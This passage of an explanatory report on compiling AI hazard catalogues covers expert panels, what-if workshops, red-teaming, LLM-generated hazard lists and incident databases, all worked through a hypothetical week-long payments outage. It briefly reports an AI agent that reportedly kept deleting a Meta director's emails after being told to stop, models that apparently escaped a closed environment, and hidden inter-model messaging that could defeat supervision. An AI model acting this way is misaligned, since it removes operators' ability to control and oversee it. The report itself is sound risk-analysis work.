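- loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts): 21.6 per cent
- dangerous capabilities: 21.6 per cent

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may respond to whatever is prominent when they judge risks outside their own field, or may care about harms the severity scale did not capture. The data cannot separate these explanations, because both the question and the people answering it differed between the two rankings.

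Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, would probably have given lower probabilities. Research on long-range forecasting has found that subject experts often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues knew this but chose subject experts because distinguishing between 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

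That is a good reason to trust the experts' distinctions, but a weaker reason to trust their percentages. It is hard to say how large the difference is here, because the estimates from forecasting tournaments, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, are for much larger disasters. One set the threshold at 800 million deaths, while the MIT-led study set it at one million. A higher estimate may also prove more accurate. Exaggeration does little damage to a catalogue if it affects every entry equally, but that isn't guaranteed when experts choose their own fields.

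The panel's result for finance is directly relevant to the payments group. The experts rated finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, and the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes payment processors in that sector. They considered finance especially vulnerable to fraud, to attacks on AI systems and to failures of those systems. The group's tree omits fraud, so the result is a reason to review the tree. The group would still have to work out which ability causes the harm and how. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

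### The future-crime workshop

University College London (UCL) gave a panel more freedom at a two-day workshop on AI and future crime in February 2019, letting participants add crimes to the list they were ranking. According to UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), researchers compiled the initial list from academic papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture. Of the 31 participants, fourteen came from universities, seven from private companies and ten from the public sector, including the police and defence. The organisers did not report which crimes the participants added, so readers cannot tell how much the open invitation contributed.

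The participants worked in small mixed groups and wrote each crime on a sticky note. They placed the notes on four grids, one each for harm, criminal profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to defeat. Each grid had 16 spaces in seven columns, with four spaces in the middle column and only one at each end. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results, put the four measures on a common scale and combined them:

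threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

Taking the smaller sum means a crime needs to be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. AI-written fake reviews, for example, would be easy to produce but ranked low because each campaign would do little harm. Crashing a financial market could do a great deal of harm, but participants doubted that anybody could do it, so it ranked in the middle.

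The final ranking had 18 categories, though UCL counted 20 crimes in its announcement. Fake audio and video used for impersonation came first. Five others also ranked as high concerns: driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news.

The grid forces people to choose, because only one crime can have the top space. The 2026 panel, by contrast, was free to rate most risks as serious, and its top five finished within 0.05 points of each other. However, the grid shows only relative positions, so one crime would have come first even if all 18 had been trivial.

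The participants talked face to face, with the drawbacks that Dalkey described, and the news seems to have affected them. During the workshop, news broke of an AI text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release. The organisers mentioned it when explaining why AI-written fake news had scored highly for achievability. They also accepted that current anxieties about elections and disinformation, some of which might prove temporary, had shaped the rankings. Participants thought AI-assisted stalking could be extremely damaging to its victims but could not operate at scale, and its low ranking reflects a decision to give more weight to scale.

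Even so, the workshop produced an idea that the payments group had missed. In "online eviction", an attacker uses AI to get people shut out of essential online services, for instance by making it look as though they have broken the rules. In a payments attack of this kind, the banks' systems would keep running, but a large share of customers could not use them. The group had pictured a system that stopped working, so neither the tree nor the list of professions included this possibility.

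*Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* describes a clearer case of a panel that generated its own entries. The participants named the problems themselves, then rated them individually for harm, profit, feasibility and ease of defeat. They named fake wallets, schemes to inflate a currency's price before selling it, investment scams, the hijacking of computers to create cryptocurrency, and ransomware, all of which were familiar crimes. Many people will name what they already know even when an open question allows them to name something new.

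### Designing a panel for a catalogue

The invitation list probably matters more than any later choice. Suppose that 5 per cent of suitable experts would think of a certain hazard. The chance that at least one member of a randomly chosen panel of *n* people names it is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 64 per cent for 20 people and 95 per cent for 60. But if only settlement specialists would think of the hazard and the organisers invite none, the chance is zero however large the panel is. The payments group should therefore invite a few people from each of many occupations, including bank operations, fraud investigation, retail and cash delivery, along with AI researchers who know what the models can do. The group should choose a rating panel differently, because people who know nothing about settlement can only add noise to a rating of it.

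The group should ask for ideas before it shows anyone its draft, because people easily overlook the gaps in a list they have seen. In the first round, panellists could name abilities and sketch how each might lead to a week without payments. The organisers would then have to merge similar answers, which gives them considerable power over the result. They can limit that power by circulating the original wording beside the merged version and inviting objections.

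Anonymity is especially useful here because a bank employee may know about a weakness that their employer would rather not discuss. It also stops junior staff from deferring to a famous professor. However, readers then can't tell whether a surprising claim comes from someone with 20 years' experience or someone guessing. The organisers could label each comment with the writer's field, provided the field is large enough to keep the writer anonymous.

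Unusual suggestions are easy to lose even when the organisers mean to keep them. Saeri and colleagues published three to five comments on each risk, and one of their criteria was that a comment should reflect a pattern across several experts. This is a sensible way to represent a panel's views, but it filters out remarks made by only one expert. For a catalogue, it would be better to publish these in a separate list, with the reason for accepting or rejecting each one.

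A consensus rule can remove them too. In the 2026 study, a rating of vulnerability or responsibility counted as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent equalled the median. (One supplementary file gives the second figure as 50 per cent.) For severity, the researchers reported the whole distribution instead of applying the rule.

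The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median rating of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes. The consensus rule may account for some of this difference. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the experts answered 5, which nearly meets the second condition. If the median is 3, the answers may be spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4, which meets the first condition but not the second.

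In the payments example, suppose only one panellist proposes the ability to mislead the engineers who are trying to restore the system. This ability could explain why the failure lasts a week, which the group's first tree left rather vague. Twenty people rate its importance. Three who have repaired a failed payment system give it 5, and the other 17 give it 2. The median is 2, and only 85 per cent of the answers are within one point of it. A catalogue limited to entries with a high median, or to entries on which the panel agreed, would leave this one out.

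The group can avoid this by using the ratings to decide what to test first, and its inclusion test to decide what stays on the list. An ability then stays if even one expert can describe a believable route from it to a week-long failure. Some odd entries will get through, but the group can send each one back to the panel with the proposed route and ask whether anyone knows of something that would block it.

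## Brainstorming with red teams and AI models

The panellists in the payments example answered from what they already knew. The working group can also try to draw out ideas that a questionnaire would not, by asking people to think like attackers, letting specialists experiment with a real AI model, or asking AI models to suggest hazards.

People call all three activities "red-teaming", but they produce different kinds of evidence. Workshop participants guess what AI might do. A specialist testing a model observes what that one model did on one day. A language model's suggestions draw heavily on what people have already written about hazards.

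### What-if workshops

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a form of brainstorming in which a facilitator uses a fixed set of guide words to move participants from one subject to the next. *Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* describes the basic format. Adapted for a catalogue, a session has five steps:

1. The facilitator explains the scope and purpose of the session, and what would count as success.
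2. The facilitator reads out a guide word, such as "timing" or "amount".
3. Participants turn it into questions that begin "what if ...?" or "how could ...?"
4. The group works out what would follow in each case.
5. Somebody writes down the AI ability that each answer depends on.

SWIFT is quick and flexible, but *Beyond FMEA*, a review of its use in healthcare, found only limited evidence about it. In the payments example, five guide words lead to three new entries.

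| Guide word | Question | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | What if every customer tried to withdraw money at once? | Spreading rumours, which is already on the list |
| Timing | What if the failure came on the busiest shopping day? | None, since the harm is greater but needs no new ability |
| Secrecy | What if the encryption that protects payments no longer worked? | Breaking the encryption that payments rely on |
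| People | What if a bank employee wanted to help the attacker? | Persuading an insider |
| Duration | What if nobody could bring the system back? | Disabling recovery systems |

The group missed encryption when it went through the professions, but people in a workshop can ask about an ability without knowing how it would work. If an AI system could break the cipher at a practical cost, banks could no longer be sure which payment instructions were genuine. They might suspend payments for more than a week while they replaced the cipher.

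Persuading an insider differs from impersonating staff, which was already on the list, because the insider helps knowingly instead of being tricked into believing a request is legitimate. Better identity checks would therefore not stop a persuaded insider.

Disabling recovery systems would have much the same effect as one panellist's suggestion, misleading the engineers who restore the service. If the group keeps both, the sabotage branch becomes:

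sabotage = (finding flaws OR impersonating staff OR persuading an insider) AND staying unnoticed AND planning AND (disabling recovery OR misleading engineers)

Sabotage now has six minimal cut sets instead of two. Under the first tree, an evaluator could rule out sabotage by showing that a model could neither find flaws nor impersonate staff. That is no longer enough, because the model might persuade an insider.

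### The Oxford workshop of 2017

An early workshop on the misuse of AI took place in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported the results a year later. Talks on the first morning covered cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and emphasised risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon, participants split into groups to discuss scenarios and then possible defences. A smaller group met the next day and voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Nobody voted on the threats, so an unusual suggestion could be kept without majority support.

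The report sorted threats into digital, physical and political security. Its examples included automated hacking, impersonation with synthetic speech, and targeted propaganda, all of which appear in some form on current lists. Brundage and colleagues also did their own research before and after the workshop, and they do not separate those findings from the participants' ideas, so it is impossible to say how many of the threats came from the workshop.

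Eleven of the 36 listed participants came from the two research institutes whose staff chaired the event, and none listed a bank, police force or power company as their employer. A group this narrow will probably produce more ideas about AI than about the systems an attacker might disrupt.

The organisers also limited the report to deliberate attacks that used technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The five-year limit made the exercise manageable but tied the list to the AI of 2017, when the field's successes were in recognising images, generating realistic pictures and playing games. None of the examples in the report's summary involves biological weapons, although one participant worked for an organisation concerned with biological risk. Biological weapons now appear in nearly every major AI company's framework.

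One example that did reach the summary was a swarm of thousands of micro-drones. Brainstorms probably favour vivid scenes like this because people remember them and enjoy adding to them. A bank that has never rehearsed restoring its records is duller, but it matters more to the payments example. A facilitator can correct for this bias by asking participants for the most boring way the harm could happen.

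### Writing before talking

The Oxford participants discussed their scenarios in groups, as people at workshops usually do. Experiments have found that people think of nearly twice as many ideas alone as in a group, roughly the opposite of what Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed.

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups talking together with the same number of people working separately. The researchers pooled the separate workers' ideas and counted repeated ideas only once. The separate workers produced more ideas in 18 experiments. The other four, all using pairs, found no difference.

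In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 German schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. In 15 minutes, four boys talking together produced about 28 different ideas on average, while four working separately produced about 74. The average quality was about the same, so the boys working separately also had more good ideas, about 9.5 against 2.5.

This may be because people in groups leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. To test the last explanation, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their group was talking. Some students had to wait until all the lights were off before speaking, while others could ignore them.

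| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, able to hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, without lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn accounted for almost all of the difference, even though people in the ordinary groups talked for only 73 per cent of the time. Each condition had only three sets of four people, but the gap was large and consistent with the earlier studies. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, suggested that the delay between having an idea and voicing it makes it harder to think of the next one. Hearing other people's ideas did not make up for the delay.

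Fear of judgement also makes people produce fewer ideas, although it was not the main cause of the groups' poor results. In another of the 1987 experiments, students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic in ordinary conditions, but only about 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to assess them.

Hazard workshops should change the third step of the what-if procedure. After each guide word, participants should write down their questions in silence before anyone speaks, much as Delphi panellists answer separately. The facilitator can then collect the sheets and remove duplicates. Participants should not score anything until they have finished writing, and it may help if their managers are not in the room.

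Discussion is still useful for the fourth step. The experiments counted short answers to everyday questions, whereas working out a route to a payments failure may need one person who understands settlement and another who understands AI. But an organiser should not judge a session by how productive it felt. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl found that even the best remedies had only raised groups to the level of people working alone, and they attributed the continuing belief in group discussion to an "illusion of group effectivity".

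### Specialists with a real model

Red-teaming in the AI industry usually means testing a model that already exists. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has brought in outside experts since 2022. The company decides which fields to cover and whom to invite, then chooses which version of the model the experts will use. It gives them an interface, instructions and a format for recording what they find. Afterwards, its staff sort the findings and turn some into tests they can repeat on later models.

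OpenAI's teams generally choose the initial fields to test, because they have seen the early results. They consider where the model has probably improved, where earlier models caused trouble, and how people will use the new one. Ideally, each field comes with a starting question about what the risk is, who would suffer from it, and who or what would cause it. The outside experts can then narrow or broaden the field. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour for the language model GPT-4, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

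These choices are sensible, but they influence what the company finds, because experts tend to notice problems in their own subjects. OpenAI would probably invite a specialist in bank settlement only if somebody there already suspected a problem with payments. If the catalogue has many entries on biology and none on settlement, that may only reflect which experts took part.

The instructions have a similar effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. Some instructions invited testers to look for any harmful behaviour, while others named a single area such as medicine. They conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, and that organisers should publish them with the results. Without the instructions, a reader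 cannot tell whether testers looked for an ability and failed to find it or never looked.

OpenAI gives experts open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. In one surprising case, people testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test to detect departures from the approved voice. For the payments group, this finding would make "impersonating staff" more specific, because an AI system that can copy a voice from an ordinary conversation needs no separate recording.

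GPT-4's testers found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a public way of writing data as ordinary characters. Base64 hides nothing from anyone who recognises it, but this seemingly trivial ability led OpenAI to study whether a model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read. If models could do that well, people might struggle to supervise their communication. Ahmad and colleagues give examples like these but no totals, so it is hard to say how often a session produces a new entry.

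The findings also depend on which version of the model is tested. A version without safeguards is useful for a catalogue because refusals can hide what a model can do. But an early version may be harder to use and less capable than the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings go out of date as models change, and that testers need more knowledge to judge the answers of stronger models.

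Testers may dismiss an ability because today's model is bad at it. Suppose a bank's security team asks a model to plan the sabotage of a fictional payment system, and the plan is hopeless. The team has learned something about that model, but removing "planning" from the catalogue would be a mistake. The team should record which version they tested, how long they spent and what tools they gave it, so that someone can repeat the test with the next version.

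### Asking AI models for hazards

An AI model can also take the place of the workshop's participants. The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Describe the system, the harm and the people involved in as much detail as possible.
2. Ask about one part of the system at a time, with one guide phrase at a time.
3. Repeat the questions from the viewpoint of different users and victims.
4. Try other models and other background documents.
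5. Have people remove duplicates and check every suggestion.

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) tested the second step on a simple water heater, using phrases such as "not provided" and "stopped too soon". In the payments example, an analyst could ask what would happen if a bank's fraud check stopped too soon, or if confirmation of a payment never arrived. Such questions also uncover accidents, which the group's first tree neglected. For the third step, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes AHA!, a tool that generates examples of harm for each group of people a system affects. Another tool, ExploreGen, suggests possible uses of a technology and classifies their risk under the EU's AI Act.

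Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared AI suggestions with two earlier expert lists of ways that automated radiotherapy planning software could fail. The lists had 68 and 290 entries. A team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers questioned four language models, each member in their own way. One member gave the model the software's user manual.

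The models made 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed. The experts scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three numbers. The average product was 36, and only three suggestions passed the high-risk threshold of 125.

All three hazards concerned responsibility for quality checks. Staff might skip a check because they assumed the software had done it, they might leave it to colleagues, or nobody might have the job of doing it. A language model may have an advantage in finding such dull hazards because it does not get bored.

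The study is good evidence that AI models can add to a long human list, but not that they do so better than people. Nair and colleagues did not have a fresh team of people make the same second attempt without AI, and such a team might also have found 79 or more new failures. The top suggestion also resembled an earlier entry about omitted quality checks. The researchers counted it as new because they thought the cause was different, but another team could reasonably have called it a duplicate.

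The models' scores were much less useful. They averaged 110, about three times the experts' average, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a test of nine leading models on 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. The models often described plausible hazards but left out important details of the situation. The best model scored only 0.261 at assigning the industry's official risk levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A catalogue-maker should therefore use AI models to suggest entries and leave the ranking to people.

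AI suggestions also tend to resemble one another. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, experts and language models listed the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer. The experts generally raised different, complementary points, while the models' lists mostly contained the same points. Each model's list, however, combined points from several experts. Consulting one model may therefore be quite like consulting a small panel of experts, but a second model will probably add less than a second panel would.

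Asking one model to play several experts may not help much either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from simulated and real experts, and the simulated experts' estimates varied less. This could reflect genuine agreement, or the simulated experts may have been less diverse than real people.

Another problem is that the best-known lists of hazardous capabilities are public, so a current model has very likely learned from the 2023 table or the many documents that cite it. If the model suggests cyber-offence, deception and self-proliferation, it may only be repeating the table. The group would learn more by giving the model material that few people have read, such as the operating procedures of the fictional payment system, and asking for hazards specific to that system.

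People should write their own list before they see the AI's. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI-generated list narrows the search in several ways. Analysts adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard of their own that it omits. Managers may also allow less time for the work. The paper's theoretical model assumes that checking takes up 60 to 70 per cent of analysts' effort, but nobody has measured this. The general idea is plausible and fits the experiments with the car that would not start.

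Siddique considers two better arrangements. People and AI can work separately and merge their lists at the end, or people can finish a list and then ask the AI what they missed. Working separately protects people more from the AI's influence, but asking the AI afterward should produce fewer duplicates, which matters to a small group with little time.

### Abilities nobody predicted

Brainstorming seems haphazard compared with a fault tree. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that an analysis has missed no significant risk. This is a fair objection to a catalogue built by brainstorming alone. A workshop may end simply because time runs out, so a hazard's absence from its list is very weak evidence that the hazard doesn't exist.

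But the systematic methods, which are the backward method, the forward method and expert panels, all begin with harms or abilities that somebody already has in mind. Specialists who experiment with a real model can discover an ability that nobody had thought of, as GPT-4o's testers apparently did. Incident reports can also reveal such abilities, but often only after somebody has been harmed.

This defence applies only to the testing of real models. What-if workshops and AI-generated lists still depend on what a person or a model can describe beforehand. Even testing finds an ability only after a developer has trained the model and may be about to release it. Testing can also miss an ability, as researchers missed GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning for months.

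Organisers can make unexpected findings more likely by reserving some of the testers' time for experiments outside their assigned fields, and by asking them to report anything surprising, even if it seems harmless. The payments group could then show these reports to people who run payment systems. An AI tester who hears a model copy a voice may think it is a curious fault, but a bank's help-desk manager would probably recognise the danger immediately.

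## Mining incident reports

Most of the payments group's entries so far come from scenarios, job descriptions and expert opinion. Incident reports, by contrast, describe events that have already happened. But they are mainly about harms, victims and companies, so the group has to work out which AI ability, if any, each report reveals.

### From a report to an entry

The work has five steps:

1. Collect reports of harms and near misses that involved an AI system.
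2. Remove duplicates, so that each event counts once.
3. Separate what the AI system contributed from what people did.
4. Name the AI's contribution as an ability, in words that would also fit other cases.
5. Count the events that involved each ability.

Removing duplicates can greatly reduce the total. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed repeated events and articles about general patterns.

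The third step is harder because the people who write reports often don't know what the AI did. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice usually can't say which model produced it, and may be wrong that one was involved at all. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. It helps to ask what a person would have had to do by hand without the AI.

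Reviewers may also read the same report differently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With revised instructions, an AI model agreed with the reviewers' final joint classifications at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. However, the researchers had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents.

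The MIT reviewers classified causes, severity, legal risk levels and types of risk, but not capabilities. Anyone who uses their data to build a catalogue has to add a column for capabilities and will probably run into similar disagreements.

### Where the reports come from

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in news articles and other documents, which human editors sort into incidents. The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sift through about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. They label an event an "incident" if an AI system led to harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm.

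The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces the MIT tracker, which classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker and the database can't independently confirm each other. AI developers also publish threat-intelligence reports about people who misused their models, and some laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Source | Size and date |
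|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to at least 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative tracker | 1,600 classified incidents |
| Anthropic's September 2026 threat report | Selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026, in seven areas of harm |
| Reports under Californian and New York law | No duty to publish them |

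The OECD's total is more than ten times as large as the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 OECD entries earlier in 2026, of which 5,312 were hazards. Late articles also inflate the total, because if a newspaper returns to an event more than four days later, the system is likely to treat the article as a separate event.

Some entries recorded as hazards are only warnings. On 2 December 2026, for example, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Elon Musk's remarks that AI could lead to human extinction. Counting such entries would measure how much people worry about AI.

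California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a few frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, the events most relevant to a catalogue of severe hazards. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires public disclosure. The EU's AI Act covers more companies, but their reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. An official with access could use such reports to improve a catalogue, but outsiders like the payments group have to rely on news coverage and what companies choose to publish.

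### A hacking campaign, step by step

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, which the company calls GTG-10007, used its Claude models in a campaign against roughly fifty organisations. Alongside the break-ins, the group searched continuously for unknown flaws in security products. AI agents examined the software, suggested where it might be weak, and tested those suggestions on laboratory copies. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

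| Step | What the coder does with the case |
|---|---|
| Collect | Take Anthropic's account and look for others, such as statements by victims |
| Remove duplicates | Record one campaign, even if several of the fifty targets report it |
| Separate | Credit the AI with examining software and testing for flaws, and the people with choosing targets and setting up the work |
| Name | Write "finding unknown software flaws" |
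| Count | Add one to that entry, with the number of possible flaws in a note |

The name "finding flaws in security products" would be too narrow because it would exclude the same work on banking software. "Hacking" would be too broad because it would also include stealing passwords and sorting stolen files, which take different skills. The case could also support a second entry, for coordinating agents, because the hackers had a lead agent divide some tasks among many others. The payments tree already includes this ability, but only as part of a bank run. This campaign suggests that it belongs under sabotage too, at least as an ability that makes an attack faster.

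It is less clear how much the hackers needed the AI. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and two members of this group were undergraduates. But one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so the group had some security experience. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but nobody can observe the same campaign without AI. A careful coder of this incident would record that AI did the work and leave open whether the group could have done it without AI.

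### Google DeepMind's list of attack skills

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a much larger set of records to decide which attack skills to test in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat-intelligence staff had catalogued. Their sources included known hacking groups' use of Gemini, Google's AI model, in more than 20 countries, as well as records of major attacks and of breaches investigated by the security firm Mandiant.

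They chose seven types of attack, judging each by how common it was, how much damage it could do and how much AI was likely to help:

- phishing
- malware
- flooding a service with traffic
- intercepting communications
- inserting commands into a website's database
- exploiting unknown flaws
- planting malicious scripts in web pages

The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. They studied Mandiant's timelines of real attacks and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in past cases. They picked 50 challenges from an outside company's private collection to test the skills needed at those bottlenecks.

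| Group of skills | What it covers | Success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible | 40% |
| Malware development | Writing programs for attacks | 30% |
| Information gathering | Researching a target and its network | 11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Turning a flaw into a working attack | 6% |

The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. That result is now dated, but the list of skills is still useful. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators had given much attention to exploiting flaws but had often neglected evasion and keeping access to a network. The payments tree supports their concern, because every route to sabotage requires the attacker to stay unnoticed.

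The list depends on expert judgement as well as the 12,000 attempts. Many of the published examples are mundane, such as looking up known flaws or improving a fraudulent email, and a simple count would probably have favoured such tasks. The researchers were able to include rarer attacks because their criteria also covered severity and likely benefit from AI. Several of the attacks that illustrate the seven types, such as NotPetya in 2017, predate today's AI models, so the list is best at showing where AI could make established attacks cheaper.

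### Three incidents for the payments list

The payments group now compares its list with the public record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Two of them are useful here, along with the hacking campaign.

| Ability | Incident | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating staff | Scammers reportedly used live deepfake video to pose as the chief executive of Veriff, an identity-checking company | Confirms an entry |
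| Finding software flaws | Hackers used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws | Confirms an entry |
| Acting outside assigned limits | An AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop | Adds an entry |

The capability in the new entry could cause a payments failure without an attacker. A bank might ask an AI agent to repair a fault in its settlement system. The agent might start deleting records that engineers need for recovery, and continue after the engineers tell it to stop. In the accidents the group had considered earlier, AI systems did only what the banks had allowed.

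However, "acting outside assigned limits" is partly a propensity. If the agent already had access to Yue's emails, it needed little skill to ignore an order. By contrast, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed considerable skill to escape a closed environment. The group can list the ability as "getting past limits set by an operator" and record beside it how often models do this without being asked.

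The record gives weaker support to another entry, spreading rumours that start a bank run. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles it identified drew little visible response from real readers. The case is good evidence that AI can mass-produce slanted news, but not that readers will act on it. Anthropic says it interrupted the operation early, so the articles might have found an audience later. The group would do better to split its entry into producing rumours, which the case confirms, and getting people to believe them.

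### Harms that never reach a database

A harm has to pass through six stages to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Somebody must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each stage add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driverless-car crash has a 70 per cent chance of passing each stage and an unfair credit decision has a 50 per cent chance:

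- crashes: 0.7⁶ ≈ 12 per cent reach the database
- credit decisions: 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent reach the database

Crashes would then look about 7.5 times as common as unfair credit decisions, even if both happened equally often.

News coverage is the clearest source of distortion. According to the AI Incident Database, its contents should be treated as representative of "public incidents", not of all known ones. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the database's media reports were almost exclusively in English, and that a single prolific contributor often supplied many of the reports on an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, warns that such databases overrepresent large AI companies in English-speaking countries.

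An editor's curiosity can also affect the count. In Atherton's list, 14 of the 25 incidents of political manipulation concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. After noticing reports of manipulated election videos there, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. The same kind of search in another small country might well produce a similar cluster. Atherton warns readers not to treat the numbers as a measure of how often harms occur.

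Other harms go unrecorded because nobody outside a private conversation knows about them. The monitor recorded three cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million American conversations that year. Their estimate is rough, since it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and many of those conversations may have led to no injury. But even if the true number were only 4,000, the monitor would have recorded fewer than one in a thousand.

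Gradual harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report. Every account in the study came from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from the children themselves.

Developers can see private conversations, but only those on their own services. Anthropic often detects an influence operation while people are still preparing it, then loses sight of it once the material is online. It also banned a user who had helped build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban did not shut down the platform because it ran on local AI models.

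Anthropic also reports that only one of its published misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, its most advanced types of model. Its safeguards may have worked, or skilled attackers may have hidden their activity or used another company's model. Readers cannot tell from the report which explanation is right, so they cannot infer that attackers have no use for such models.

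Different sources can give very different impressions of AI misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, in an analysis of incidents up to 2025, classed most of the recent incidents caused by malicious people as fraud, scams or targeted attacks, and very few as cyberattacks. Anthropic, by contrast, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 per cent of them used AI to write malware. Fraud victims have a reason to talk to journalists, while evidence of people using AI to write malware is mainly found in the AI developer's own records.

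### Cheap and frequent misuse

Even a complete record of incidents would be weighted towards cheap, frequent misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. Atherton's list includes 27 incidents involving scams and impersonation, and 11 involving AI agents, cybersecurity or similar misuse.

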